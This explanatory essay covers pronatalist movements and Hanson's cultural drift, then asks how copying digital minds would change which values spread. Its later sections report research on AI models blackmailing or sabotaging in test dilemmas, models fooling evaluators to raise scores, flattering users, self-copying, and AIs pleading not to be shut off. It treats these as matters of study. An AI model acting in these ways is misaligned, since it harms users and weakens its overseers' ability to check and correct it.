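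They also disagree about whose births should rise. Dolan told NPR it was a tragedy that liberals were not raising children with their own interests and talents. Some participants hoped to "outbreed the left", in Compact's words, while others regretted that the cause had become partisan. NPR also found that a conference sponsor publishes books claiming that Black people are inherently less intelligent, and that at least one speaker has promoted the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about a plot to replace white populations with immigrants. Dolan defended inviting people whom others call racist, saying that excluding them would shut out many thoughtful people. Simone Collins called white nationalism "obviously evil" but partly defended claims about genetic differences between groups.

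The movement has supporters in government. Vice-President JD Vance has suggested giving parents extra votes, which would increase large families' political weight immediately rather than two decades later, when their children have grown up. In February 2025 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, told his department to favour communities with high marriage and birth rates. If those communities are also more religious or conservative, the rule could widen existing differences in family size.

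The coalition remains small and divided. In *The anti-family Right* (2026), the conservative writer Carney complains that part of the American right now sneers at marriage and pregnant women. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem*, 2026), law professor Michelle Oberman calls the partnership between technology investors and religious conservatives an "alliance of convenience" and predicts that its agenda will not raise birth rates.

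### Hanson on insular, fertile subcultures

Robin Hanson thinks selection will end the decline in births, whatever governments do. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that fertility falls as societies grow richer because mass media spread the norms of a world elite that admires careers more than parenthood. He says that national cultures, once distinct, have converged. A group can keep having large families only if it keeps out the elite's norms, so he expects future populations to descend mostly from groups that are both fertile and insular. He calculates that a population that halved every two generations would take about 1,600 years to die out, which he considers ample time for selection to reverse the decline.

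In the Overcoming Bias post *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson thinks Amish-like cultures are the most likely to win out. Their rejection of technology is a handicap today, but he expects it to matter less once a shrinking world economy produces few innovations. He also says Christians outbred the rest of the Roman Empire, although births explain only a small part of their growth.

Low fertility is Hanson's main example of what he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he argued that many separate cultures used to compete, and that war and famine eliminated those with harmful customs. In his view, there are now few distinct cultures and little such pressure, so norms can change in harmful directions without anything correcting them.

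Hanson values much of modern culture and expects an Amish-like successor to discard a lot of it. He proposes that people who share modern culture start subcultures that keep most of it but try different approaches to sex roles, marriage and parenting. Overcoming Bias' *Authorized Heretics* adds that the parent culture should tolerate and even help groups that break away. Hanson also wants people to preserve useful knowledge in simple forms that an Amish-like society might accept, and he warns against forcing such groups to assimilate, since their birth rates might then collapse too.

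Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix* argues that family norms change only as part of a whole package, so testing new ones requires many new "cults" that last for generations. It predicts that, most likely, the attempt will fail and descendants of the Amish and Haredim will take over.

### Whether isolation can survive growth

One of Hanson's readers objects that 300 million Amish could not all live in small farming communities, so they would have to move to cities, meet outsiders and have smaller families. Others reply that the danger is mixing with outsiders rather than city life, and that a large group could build its own towns. The Haredim are evidence for this second view, since they average about six children in an urban country. But they rely on other Israelis for much of the tax revenue that supports them and most of the soldiers who defend them. A group that became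 the majority would have to train its own engineers, doctors and officers, which requires schooling that the Amish and many Haredi men now avoid. Hanson accepts that they would find it difficult to run and defend a whole economy.

Contact with outsiders has often lowered a group's birth rate before the group became large. Hanson cites Mormons, who still have larger families than other Americans, as a group at risk of assimilation. The Hutterites are harder for him to explain. Their birth rate roughly halved even though they remained isolated and nearly all their children stayed in the group, so isolation may be necessary for lasting high fertility but does not guarantee it.

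Another reader on Overcoming Bias suggests that a low-fertility culture might also survive by continuing to recruit from fertile ones. In the earlier two-group example, recruitment kept the group with 1.6 children per woman at a fifth of the population. The Collinses would answer that recruits will run out as resistance to recruitment spreads. Whether they do depends on how much of that resistance children inherit and whether recruiters find new ways to persuade.

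*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection. If Amish culture replaces liberal culture because it has more children, selection is working normally, so it is unclear why drift is a problem for humanity. Hanson's fears about losing innovation and liberality reflect the values of his own culture. The objection is sound, since a value's spread is no reason to hold it, but it doesn't refute Hanson's prediction or his advice to people who already want modern values to last. They have a practical reason to care about births, provided that the methods used to keep children in the culture don't destroy the values they are meant to protect.

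That future may also be less bleak than he fears. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that many open-minded people come from insular, high-fertility groups, and cites estimates that about a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans. But the openness of those descendants means that the Puritans, though fertile, failed to preserve their original outlook.

### Campaigns that tried to raise births

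A campaign can probably change how many children people have, at least for a while. In late 2007 Patriarch Ilia II of the Georgian Orthodox Church offered to baptise, and become godfather to, every third or later child of married Orthodox couples. He eventually had tens of thousands of godchildren. Registered births in Georgia rose from about 49,000 in 2007 to about 63,000 in 2009. The demographer Lyman Stone has argued that the offer contributed to this rise, because third and later births increased among the married couples it targeted. Better registration and economic changes may explain some of the increase, and later family benefits make the offer's lasting effect harder to judge. By 2023 births had fallen to about 40,000, partly because fewer women were of childbearing age.

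The offer was voluntary and required few resources, but it relied on a trusted leader in a country where more than four in five people were Orthodox. A new movement has no such leader. We can also learn little from infant baptisms about how many people will stay in the church, since the first of these children are only now reaching adulthood.

Coercion has had larger effects, but it has also done terrible harm. Romania banned abortion for most women in 1966 and restricted contraception. Its birth rate nearly doubled the next year, then fell back as people found ways around the ban, and many women died from illegal abortions. Dolan said in Catholic News Agency's *Catholic perspectives set to weigh in at upcoming natalism conference* that simple cash incentives are less likely to work than reforms.

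### Why new movements may lose their children

It is easier for a committed couple to have many children than to keep them in the movement. A group that averages eight children per woman needs to keep only a quarter of them to replace itself. But early losses can hurt a small movement in ways the growth factor doesn't measure. If three of a family's eight children stay and the nearest like-minded family lives 500 miles away, those three may have nobody to marry who shares their upbringing.

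In older communities such as the Amish, a child's relatives, coworkers and possible spouses live by the same rules. Quiverfull and the Collinses' project began with scattered families who found one another through books, conferences and the internet. Apart from their parents and a few other adults, everyone their children meet sets a different example. Dolan, who runs a paid men's society called Exit, seems to recognise the problem. He told Mother Jones that Exit's meetings help members find families whose children could befriend and date their own.

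Temporary communities do not solve the problem of keeping children in the group. Zuzalu, a 2023 experiment backed by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, brought about 200 people together for two months. Buterin reports that its successors became shorter and more generic, and he now favours permanent sites. Hanson thinks even permanent sites would be far too open to outside influence to retain children over generations.

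People who start a new culture have usually rejected the one they grew up in. If that willingness to break away is partly heritable, or if children learn it by example, the second generation may be unusually ready to leave. The Amish, by contrast, descend from many generations of people who stayed. They also belong to the minority of sects that survived, so their retention is a poor guide to what a typical new group can expect.

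### Women's and children's freedom

Critics fear these movements will raise births by narrowing women's choices. At the 2023 conference, the businessman Charles Haywood said women generally should not have careers and society should stigmatise those who do. Oberman argues that the American alliance's programme so far consists mainly of making contraception less trusted, more expensive and harder to get. *The Heritage Foundation's Troubling "Pro-Natalist" Agenda* (Kim, 2026) criticises the conservative think tank for blaming feminism for low fertility and proposing remedies hostile to women.

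Pronatalists give different answers. Scott Yenor, a political scientist who attended the 2025 conference, told Mother Jones that most women would rather stay at home with their children. The Collinses reject Haywood's view, saying they defend reproductive rights and don't want anyone to have unwanted children. They warn that governments will turn to coercion if voluntary efforts fail. Simone hopes to have as many as 14 children, though she has had every child by caesarean section, which becomes riskier with each birth. She told Baxter that she would stop if doctors said that she or the baby would die.

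The children do not choose to take part in the project. Parents who need them to carry on a culture have a reason to limit their schooling and outside friendships, and those limits make it harder for the children to leave. Justice Douglas raised a similar concern about Amish children in his dissent in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The Collinses reply that their home gives children more freedom than school does. Hanson's remedy has another drawback, because it requires many experimental communities, most of which would presumably fail after children had grown up in them.

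A group can try to keep its children by making its way of life attractive or by making it hard for them to leave. Founders who want to preserve openness and women's independence can't rely much on the second method without giving up some of what they hope to pass on. They would need daughters with an education, an income and friends outside the group to choose large families and stay.

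## What changes when a mind can be copied

Amish and Haredi parents spend about two decades raising each child, and some of those children still leave the community. A digital mind would need no upbringing, because its owner could copy it as an adult with its values already in place. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that population changes that take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Whether values would change as quickly also depends on who gets the computers and what each new version keeps from the last.

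### Copying compared with birth

| | Human birth | Copying a digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | About 25 to 30 years | Almost none, if hardware is free |
| Cost | Years of care, food, housing and schooling | Hardware and electricity |
| Maturity at creation | A newborn | The skills and values of the original |
| Fidelity of values | Children often differ from their parents | Exact for a copy, uncertain for a retrained successor |
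| Chance of leaving | About 15% among the Amish, 13.5% among Haredim | None while the copy stays unchanged |
| Ceiling on numbers | Women's fertile years, then land, housing and work | The supply of hardware |

Biology limits how fast a value can spread through births. If every woman in a group had ten children, as married Hutterite women once did, and every child survived and stayed, the group would grow fivefold each generation, or about 5.5% a year. Software has no such limit, and the owner of a digital mind could copy each copy immediately. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with the nine months humans need to produce an infant.

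A copy also has one source instead of two parents, so a lineage of digital minds would not lose members through mixed marriages or a shortage of like-minded partners.

Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a humanlike digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. Virtual goods usually cost less than housing and transport, and software does not fall ill. They imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one person could run 120 digital minds for the same length of time.

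Digital minds could also think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than people. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that, at first, doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware. A lineage of a hundred minds running at ten times human speed would therefore need about as much hardware as a lineage of a thousand running at human speed. The second lineage has ten times as many minds, but both do the same amount of thinking. A lineage's share of computing power may be a better guide to the weight of its values than its number of copies.

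### The same rise in centuries or in months

The log-odds formula shows how much the speed of reproduction matters. Suppose that one person in a million holds a value, and that its holders grow in number 3% a year faster than everyone else. This is roughly the Amish growth rate set against a population of constant size. For the value to reach half the population, its odds have to rise about a millionfold:

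years needed = log(1,000,000) ÷ log(1.03) = 467

Now suppose that the holders are digital minds with a growth advantage of 10% a day. Replacing 1.03 with 1.10 gives 145 days.

| Share of the population | Advantage of 3% a year | Advantage of 10% a day |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Start | Start |
| 1% | 312 years | 97 days |
| 50% | 467 years | 145 days |
| 99% | 623 years | 193 days |

In both cases, the value stays below 1% for the first two thirds of the time it takes to reach half. After that, people have far less time to respond in the faster case. Israelis had 77 years to respond as the Haredi share of the population rose from 2.6% to 12.9%. With an advantage of 10% a day, the same rise would take 18 days.

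The 10% figure is only an illustration. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) suggests that if people could be copied, the economy might double every year or even every month. If one lineage doubled every year while the others stayed the same size, it would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 20 years, which is less than one human generation. If it doubled every month, this would take about 20 months.

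### When hardware is limited

Growth of 10% a day could not last long. One mind would become a million in 145 days and more than a quadrillion in a year, and each copy would need hardware to run on. Shulman and Bostrom think manufacturers could build hardware quickly as long as the hardware's output covered its cost. But if production continued until a digital mind earned only its running costs, wages could fall below what humans need to live on. Obsolete digital minds might not be able to support themselves either.

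While the amount of hardware is growing, a lineage can become a smaller share of the population without losing members, as non-Haredi Israelis have. Once the amount is fixed and all of it is in use, a lineage can add a copy that runs at the same speed only if someone switches off another mind.

Suppose a fixed set of computers runs a million minds, half of them from lineage A. If A's odds rise by 10% in a day, A gains about 24,000 places and the other lineages lose the same number. A grows by less than 5%, and the rest of the rise in its odds comes from the others' losses. The formula still gives 145 days for A to go from one in a million to half the population, because it uses only the ratio of the two growth factors.

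That ratio now depends on how the computers are divided up:

- If every lineage has a fixed quota, the shares never change, however quickly any of the minds could copy themselves.
- If computers go to lineages each week in proportion to their earnings, and A earns 5% more per computer than the rest, A's odds rise by 5% a week. It needs 283 weeks, or nearly five and a half years, to get from one in a million to half.
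- If a single owner controls all the computers and prefers A, A can replace every other lineage in a day.

Copying is so easy in all three cases that it no longer limits a lineage's growth. Computing power is the limit instead, so selection favours whatever leads the people or institutions that control the computers to give a lineage more computing power.

### Growth without selection

AI companies already run thousands of instances of one model. These instances share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. If a company goes from a thousand instances to a million, every value in the lineage is as common within it as before. There is no selection within the lineage because its members don't vary, and variation is Lewontin's first condition for selection. Two lineages with different values also keep their shares of the population if they grow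 equally fast, so selection between them begins only when their growth rates differ.

The result changes if humans are part of the same population. A million copies of one mind could then make its values more common even with no rival lineage, because humans would make up a smaller share of the total. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could vastly outnumber humans within a fairly short time. They also note that an exact copy might be the same individual running in a second place, rather than a new one. On that view, it is unclear whether a million copies should count as a million holders of a value or as one.

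Copies that start out identical may diverge as they have different experiences. Karnofsky imagines digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep only the most successful version and make many copies of it. If the experience that led to that version's success also changed its values, the new copies will have the changed values too.

Companies also replace their models often. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic changed the safety training of its Claude models after Claude 4, its leading model family in 2025. By the paper's publication in May 2026, versions 4.5 and 4.6 had followed. That December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) compared Claude Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors.

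Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead owners to replace digital minds often, because an owner can delete an old one and immediately run a mature copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. The replacement can be finished within a day, so a formula for steady growth describes it poorly. The old edition's values survive only to the extent that the new edition shares them.

### Whether a successor keeps the same values

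An exact copy of a mind starts with all the values of the original, whereas Amish and Haredi schools cannot guarantee that children will adopt all of their parents' values. Karnofsky adds that digital people need not age or die, and that whoever controls their virtual environment could reset a whole community to an earlier state if its rulers or main religion were about to change. Such lock-in would be far stricter than any human community has achieved, though someone outside could still alter or destroy the computers.

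Two copies of a model with identical weights could act as if they held different values if their instructions differed. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a fictional scenario that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it gave the AI another name.

Retraining changes a model's weights and can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised ways to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in other models. Each attempt involved about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the best methods reduced the faults significantly.

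It is harder to know whether such a change extends beyond the situations used in training. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

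But training so close to the test mainly improved results on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in these dilemmas, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A different set of examples, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test with one twenty-eighth as much text and gave better results on a broader audit.

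A new model could therefore match its predecessor on every test its developer runs and still differ in ways those tests don't measure. Similarly, a survey of religion would count the Duggar daughters as having stayed in the faith and miss the ways they differ from their parents.

Developers can also pass on values in writing. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training that rewarded the model for good behaviour.

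This resembles oblique transmission, since each new model learns from a text its developer supplies. Older models also help shape the training data. Claude rewrote the answers in the advice examples to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the test dilemmas instead of about 1%.

Training models on the same text does not guarantee that they will have the same values. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

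*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended values. A company that changed only an early stage of training might therefore unintentionally start a lineage with new values.

### Traits that pass through training data

Models increasingly learn from text written by other models, and a trait can pass between them even when the text never mentions it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In one of the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that favoured owls produced lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too.

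In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the process for ten generations. They trained three copies of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and asked each to continue thousands of number sequences. They threw out every answer that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced the numbers for the next generation.

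The teachers always named owls when answering a set of questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Most of the drop came in the first generation. Each later generation kept about 86% of the previous one's rate through the fifth, and about 93% after that. The experiment cannot show whether the preference would eventually vanish or level off.

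A model could also have the preference without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions, the tenth generation never named owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl training. When they added one tenth-generation model's difference to the original model's activity, the original model began naming owls, even without the default instructions.

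These three lineages were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models because most of their answers were usable lists of numbers. Other models had the same training and the same perfect score for naming owls but answered mostly in words, so almost none of their output reached a student. In one such lineage, the trait did not pass on at all.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this method produces the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds subliminal learning without LoRA, and between models that differ in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Its experiments include very small models, so the effect may be weaker or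 stronger in leading ones. If it occurs there, a company that trained on a rival's output could pick up some of the rival model's traits. A value could spread through this horizontal transmission between lineages even if its original lineage was losing computing power.

Traits can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. A test for only the teacher's trait would miss the related one.

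When training text expresses a trait openly, the trait usually fades or holds steady over generations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on answers or documents written by the previous one. With enough examples, a trait could last for 20 generations without growing stronger. In the experiments with documents, the trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth also tended to damage the model. For example, one model that became extremely superstitious answered mostly in lucky emojis.

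Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues used a different method, in which they kept training the same model and, in each round, taught it to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. The growth mostly disappeared when they started each round from the original model instead. Values may therefore drift further when a company keeps updating one model than when it starts afresh each time.

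Choosing which answers go into the next round of training is also a kind of selection, within a lineage. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a company and the public both choose among a model's outputs before each retraining. If the two share any favourites, only those survive in the long run, in proportion to how common they were at the start. If they share none, the company's choices determine what can survive, and the public chooses from what is left. The result assumes that preferences never change and that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, so real lineages would probably keep more variety.

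Developers may also find it harder to check what a new model has kept. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore reveal less about its aims, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to monitor its internal activity directly.

Small losses of fidelity matter a lot when they recur often. Suppose a lineage grows by 10% a day while the others stay the same size, but retraining makes 5% of its members adopt the others' values each day. The number who keep the original value grows by only 4.5% a day (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045). By the earlier formula for two groups, the value levels off at 45% of the population, whereas without these losses it would pass half after 145 days. If 10% switch values each day, the value dies out. The hypothetical group A could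 lose 15% of its children and still reach nearly 80% of the population because it lost them only once a generation, after tripling its numbers.

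## Who decides which minds are copied

Human parents decide how many children to have, and the children later decide whether to keep their parents' way of life. A digital mind leaves copies only if someone who controls computers runs them. Today AI companies make that choice based on what their customers like, much as breeders choose which animals to mate. An owner of many digital minds could instead consider only profit, and run more copies of any mind that earned more than the hardware it runs on costs. If digital minds came to control money or computers, they could copy themselves.

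The same mind could be copied often under one of these arrangements and rarely under another. Customers favour minds that are useful and pleasant to deal with. An owner cares about pleasantness only if customers pay for it, and might prefer a rude mind that works twice as fast. A mind that copies itself has to cover its costs and also want copies more than anything else it could buy.

Suppose two lineages own what they earn. The richer one makes a yearly profit of 30% of the price of its hardware and spends a tenth of that on new copies, so it grows by 3% a year. The poorer one makes 10% and spends all of it on copies, so it grows by 10% a year. From an equal start, the poorer lineage is ten times larger after about 35 years. An owner choosing by profit would have copied the richer one. Of these arrangements, self-copying is the most like selection among human families. The Amish outgrow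 their neighbours because they have more children, not because they earn more.

### Hanson's brain emulations

Robin Hanson, who expects insular, fertile groups to dominate the human population, also describes a world of digital minds in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Each of these minds, called an em, emulates a particular person's brain, and almost all ems are copies of a few people. Ems reproduce by exact copying, often as whole teams, and competition keeps their wages close to what it costs to run them. Most copies are made only to finish a short task.

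Hanson expects the em world to start from only a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Most would be among the most productive people alive, and each could give rise to a clan of billions or even trillions. Hanson expects ems to be comfortable with copying as well as good at their jobs, because even a brilliant engineer would leave few successors if they refused to be one of a million copies or to stop existing after an afternoon's work.

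Copying the founders would also spread their other values. If one founder's clan made up a tenth of all ems, a tenth of ems would start with that founder's religion and politics, whether or not these helped anyone work. These values would spread through their link to productivity, as the gene in Rowthorn's model spread through its link to religion. Some values would vanish by chance. A belief that one person in ten thousand holds would probably have no holder among a thousand founders.

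The economist Bryan Caplan thinks selection would go much further. On Econlib (2016), he suggests that employers who can choose a tiny sample of humanity would pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he argues that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the situations in which the copies woke up. Most people feel little sympathy for non-humans, so he expects the law to offer ems little protection and a large majority of them to be effectively slaves.

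But employers in a low-wage economy don't need unusually servile people if ordinary ones will agree to create copies who earn low wages. Many might, especially those who don't think of a copy as themselves. Suppose that half of the world's 8 billion people would agree, and that willingness is unrelated to skill. An employer who wants a thousand of them can then take the most skilled one in four million. If the employer insists on people who would hand over everything they earn, and only one person in a million would, the pool shrinks to 8,000 and the employer has to take one in eight, who would be much less skilled on average.

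This argument is strongest for the first round of copying. Employers repeat the choice many times in later rounds, so small differences add up. If two clans are equally skilled but one needs more leisure to stay content, employers will keep making more copies of the other.

### Hendrycks on competition between AI companies

Selection could also begin without brain emulations. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among AI developers will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AIs will vary because companies and armies want them for different jobs. New versions will resemble earlier ones because developers adapt old models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. And some versions will spread more than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to remove.

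Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it spreads an AI's information at the expense of humans, even if the AI doesn't intend this. He expects competition to favour such traits. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes perform better. A company can easily switch off a stand-alone AI, but may keep one that its daily operations depend on. People may also protect AIs that are charming, that imitate dead relatives or that plead not to be turned off.

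Hendrycks argues that the people nominally in control of AI often have little freedom to select against these traits. A company that drops a profitable but deceptive model may lose customers to a rival that keeps one, and other systems may come to depend on a model so heavily that removing it is impractical. He therefore sees no useful distinction between artificial and natural selection in AI development.

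### Whether AI development is more like breeding

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that this distinction matters most. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from mating. AI developers can likewise select for honesty and obedience. Boudry and Friederich still think AI could be dangerous, since some breeders have produced vicious dogs and an army could want lethal AI.

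They also doubt that competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This comparison works best where customers can see the harm, as they can with a plane crash. A user may never find out that a chatbot hid a mistake.

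Training also differs from random mutation. Engineers change models on purpose and in large steps, and companies borrow one another's improvements, which weakens the link between a model's success and the spread of its values.

Even so, developers who try to select for honesty could fail. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If fooling the evaluators adds to an AI's score in the same way as real ability, selection increases both. For example, a design that earns eight points for good work loses to one that earns seven for good work and two for making its mistakes look right. A tendency to mislead can raise scores without any motive behind it, so Harris's result avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide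 its motives from its developers. Harris suggests allocating computing power by results on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement.

Copies of one mind also have less reason to compete than animals do. They hold the same values, so deleting one does not make those values rarer if another takes its place. Hanson's temporary ems belong to successful clans, though each em soon ends. Hendrycks accepts that an AI can be selfish in his sense without preserving itself, and he counts help between similar AIs as selfish because it spreads the information they share. His argument is therefore about competition between lineages, and between AIs and humans, not among individual copies.

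Both sides agree that self-copying AI would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers, he and Friederich would expect selfish traits to evolve. The two sides disagree about how close this is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They add that human-controlled breeding can go wrong too, because evaluators test only outward behaviour and can miss rare failures. Boudry points out that computer viruses have spread on their own since the 1980s without taking over the internet, because a whole industry hunts them down. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that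 the AI systems' ability to copy themselves did not evolve. It is therefore not evidence that selection has already favoured AIs that tend to copy themselves.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AIs' survival depends only on money. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

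In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. For comparison, they ran a version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round.

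| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

When agents were charged per token, one that wrote 300 tokens per answer lost 200 units a round and went bankrupt in the sixth round. The instructions that spread included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents that followed them skipped the written working that leads to correct answers, so accuracy collapsed even though the market did not penalise accuracy. The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules and received no feedback.

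The rise in accuracy with random removal was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may make instructions more thorough. Selection may therefore explain only part of the improvement in the market with fines.

The trait that spread in this experiment was a working habit rather than a value, but the result shows how an owner who selects only for low cost can change a trait nobody meant to select. A willingness to cut corners could spread the same way wherever customers can't check the work.

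### Why current models and personas stay or go

One model may replace another for reasons unrelated to their values. Few decisions about current models clearly meet Lewontin's conditions for selection on values.

AI companies often decide which models to keep running based on price. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work at a much lower cost. OpenAI acknowledged that developers liked GPT-4.5's humour and nuance, and promised to bring these qualities to later models, but it chose between the two models on usefulness and cost.

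Benchmark scores also affect which models spread. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) assumes that high-scoring models attract more users and so leave more descendants. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) also describes a selection pressure, researchers' choice of benchmarks, but it acts on the designs of AI systems, which can be more or less useful without having values.

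A high rank does not guarantee that a model will be copied. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Users had voted for a chatty style, which is not quite the same as usefulness or a value.

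Selecting models by user approval comes closer to selecting them for their values. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained with an added signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, although people in small trials had liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said the ratings had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Users' ratings had favoured a disposition to agree with them, as Hendrycks would predict, and OpenAI then selected against that disposition. According to an article on Human Progress, companies can be expected to correct chatbots that behave dangerously, but companies can do this only if someone notices the problem.

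Users have also defended a model they were attached to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many people protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend. In response, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and gave GPT-5 some of the old model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This is weaker evidence of selection on values than the flattery case, because a model can be made warmer without changing what it values.

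A retired model can also return, unlike an extinct species. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying users, many of whom valued its character. The model's character affected whether it stayed in use, but keeping one old model available hardly changes which values are common among AIs.

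Some users spread chatbot personas. In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez collected posts by people whose chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas. Some of them published prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other chats, and some campaigned for AI rights. A persona that encourages its users to do this should leave more copies than one that doesn't, which would be selection on a disposition to spread. Lopez's examples can't show how strong the effect is, because they don't include the personas that failed to spread.

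People may also copy one another's AI because it works. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who compare results and copy their more successful peers, both in which AI model they choose and in the general attitude they give it. These users tell one another how satisfied they are but not what strategy their assistants follow, which they often don't know themselves. An attitude could therefore become common because it gets good results, before the people who adopt it understand why it does.

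## Which values copying would favour

Selection among digital minds favours any value that leads a lineage to use its resources to grow. A wish for copies does this directly, while other values do it indirectly, for example by making a mind better at its job. Values that use up resources without helping the lineage grow become rarer, even if every mind that holds them does well.

Copying as fast as possible isn't always the best way to grow. A lineage that spends this year's income on better tools may have more copies in ten years than one that spends it on copies right away. Vallstrom (2024) points out in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that most animal species do not reproduce as fast as they could. Crowded conditions with few deaths tend to favour slower reproduction.

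### The cost of caring about other things

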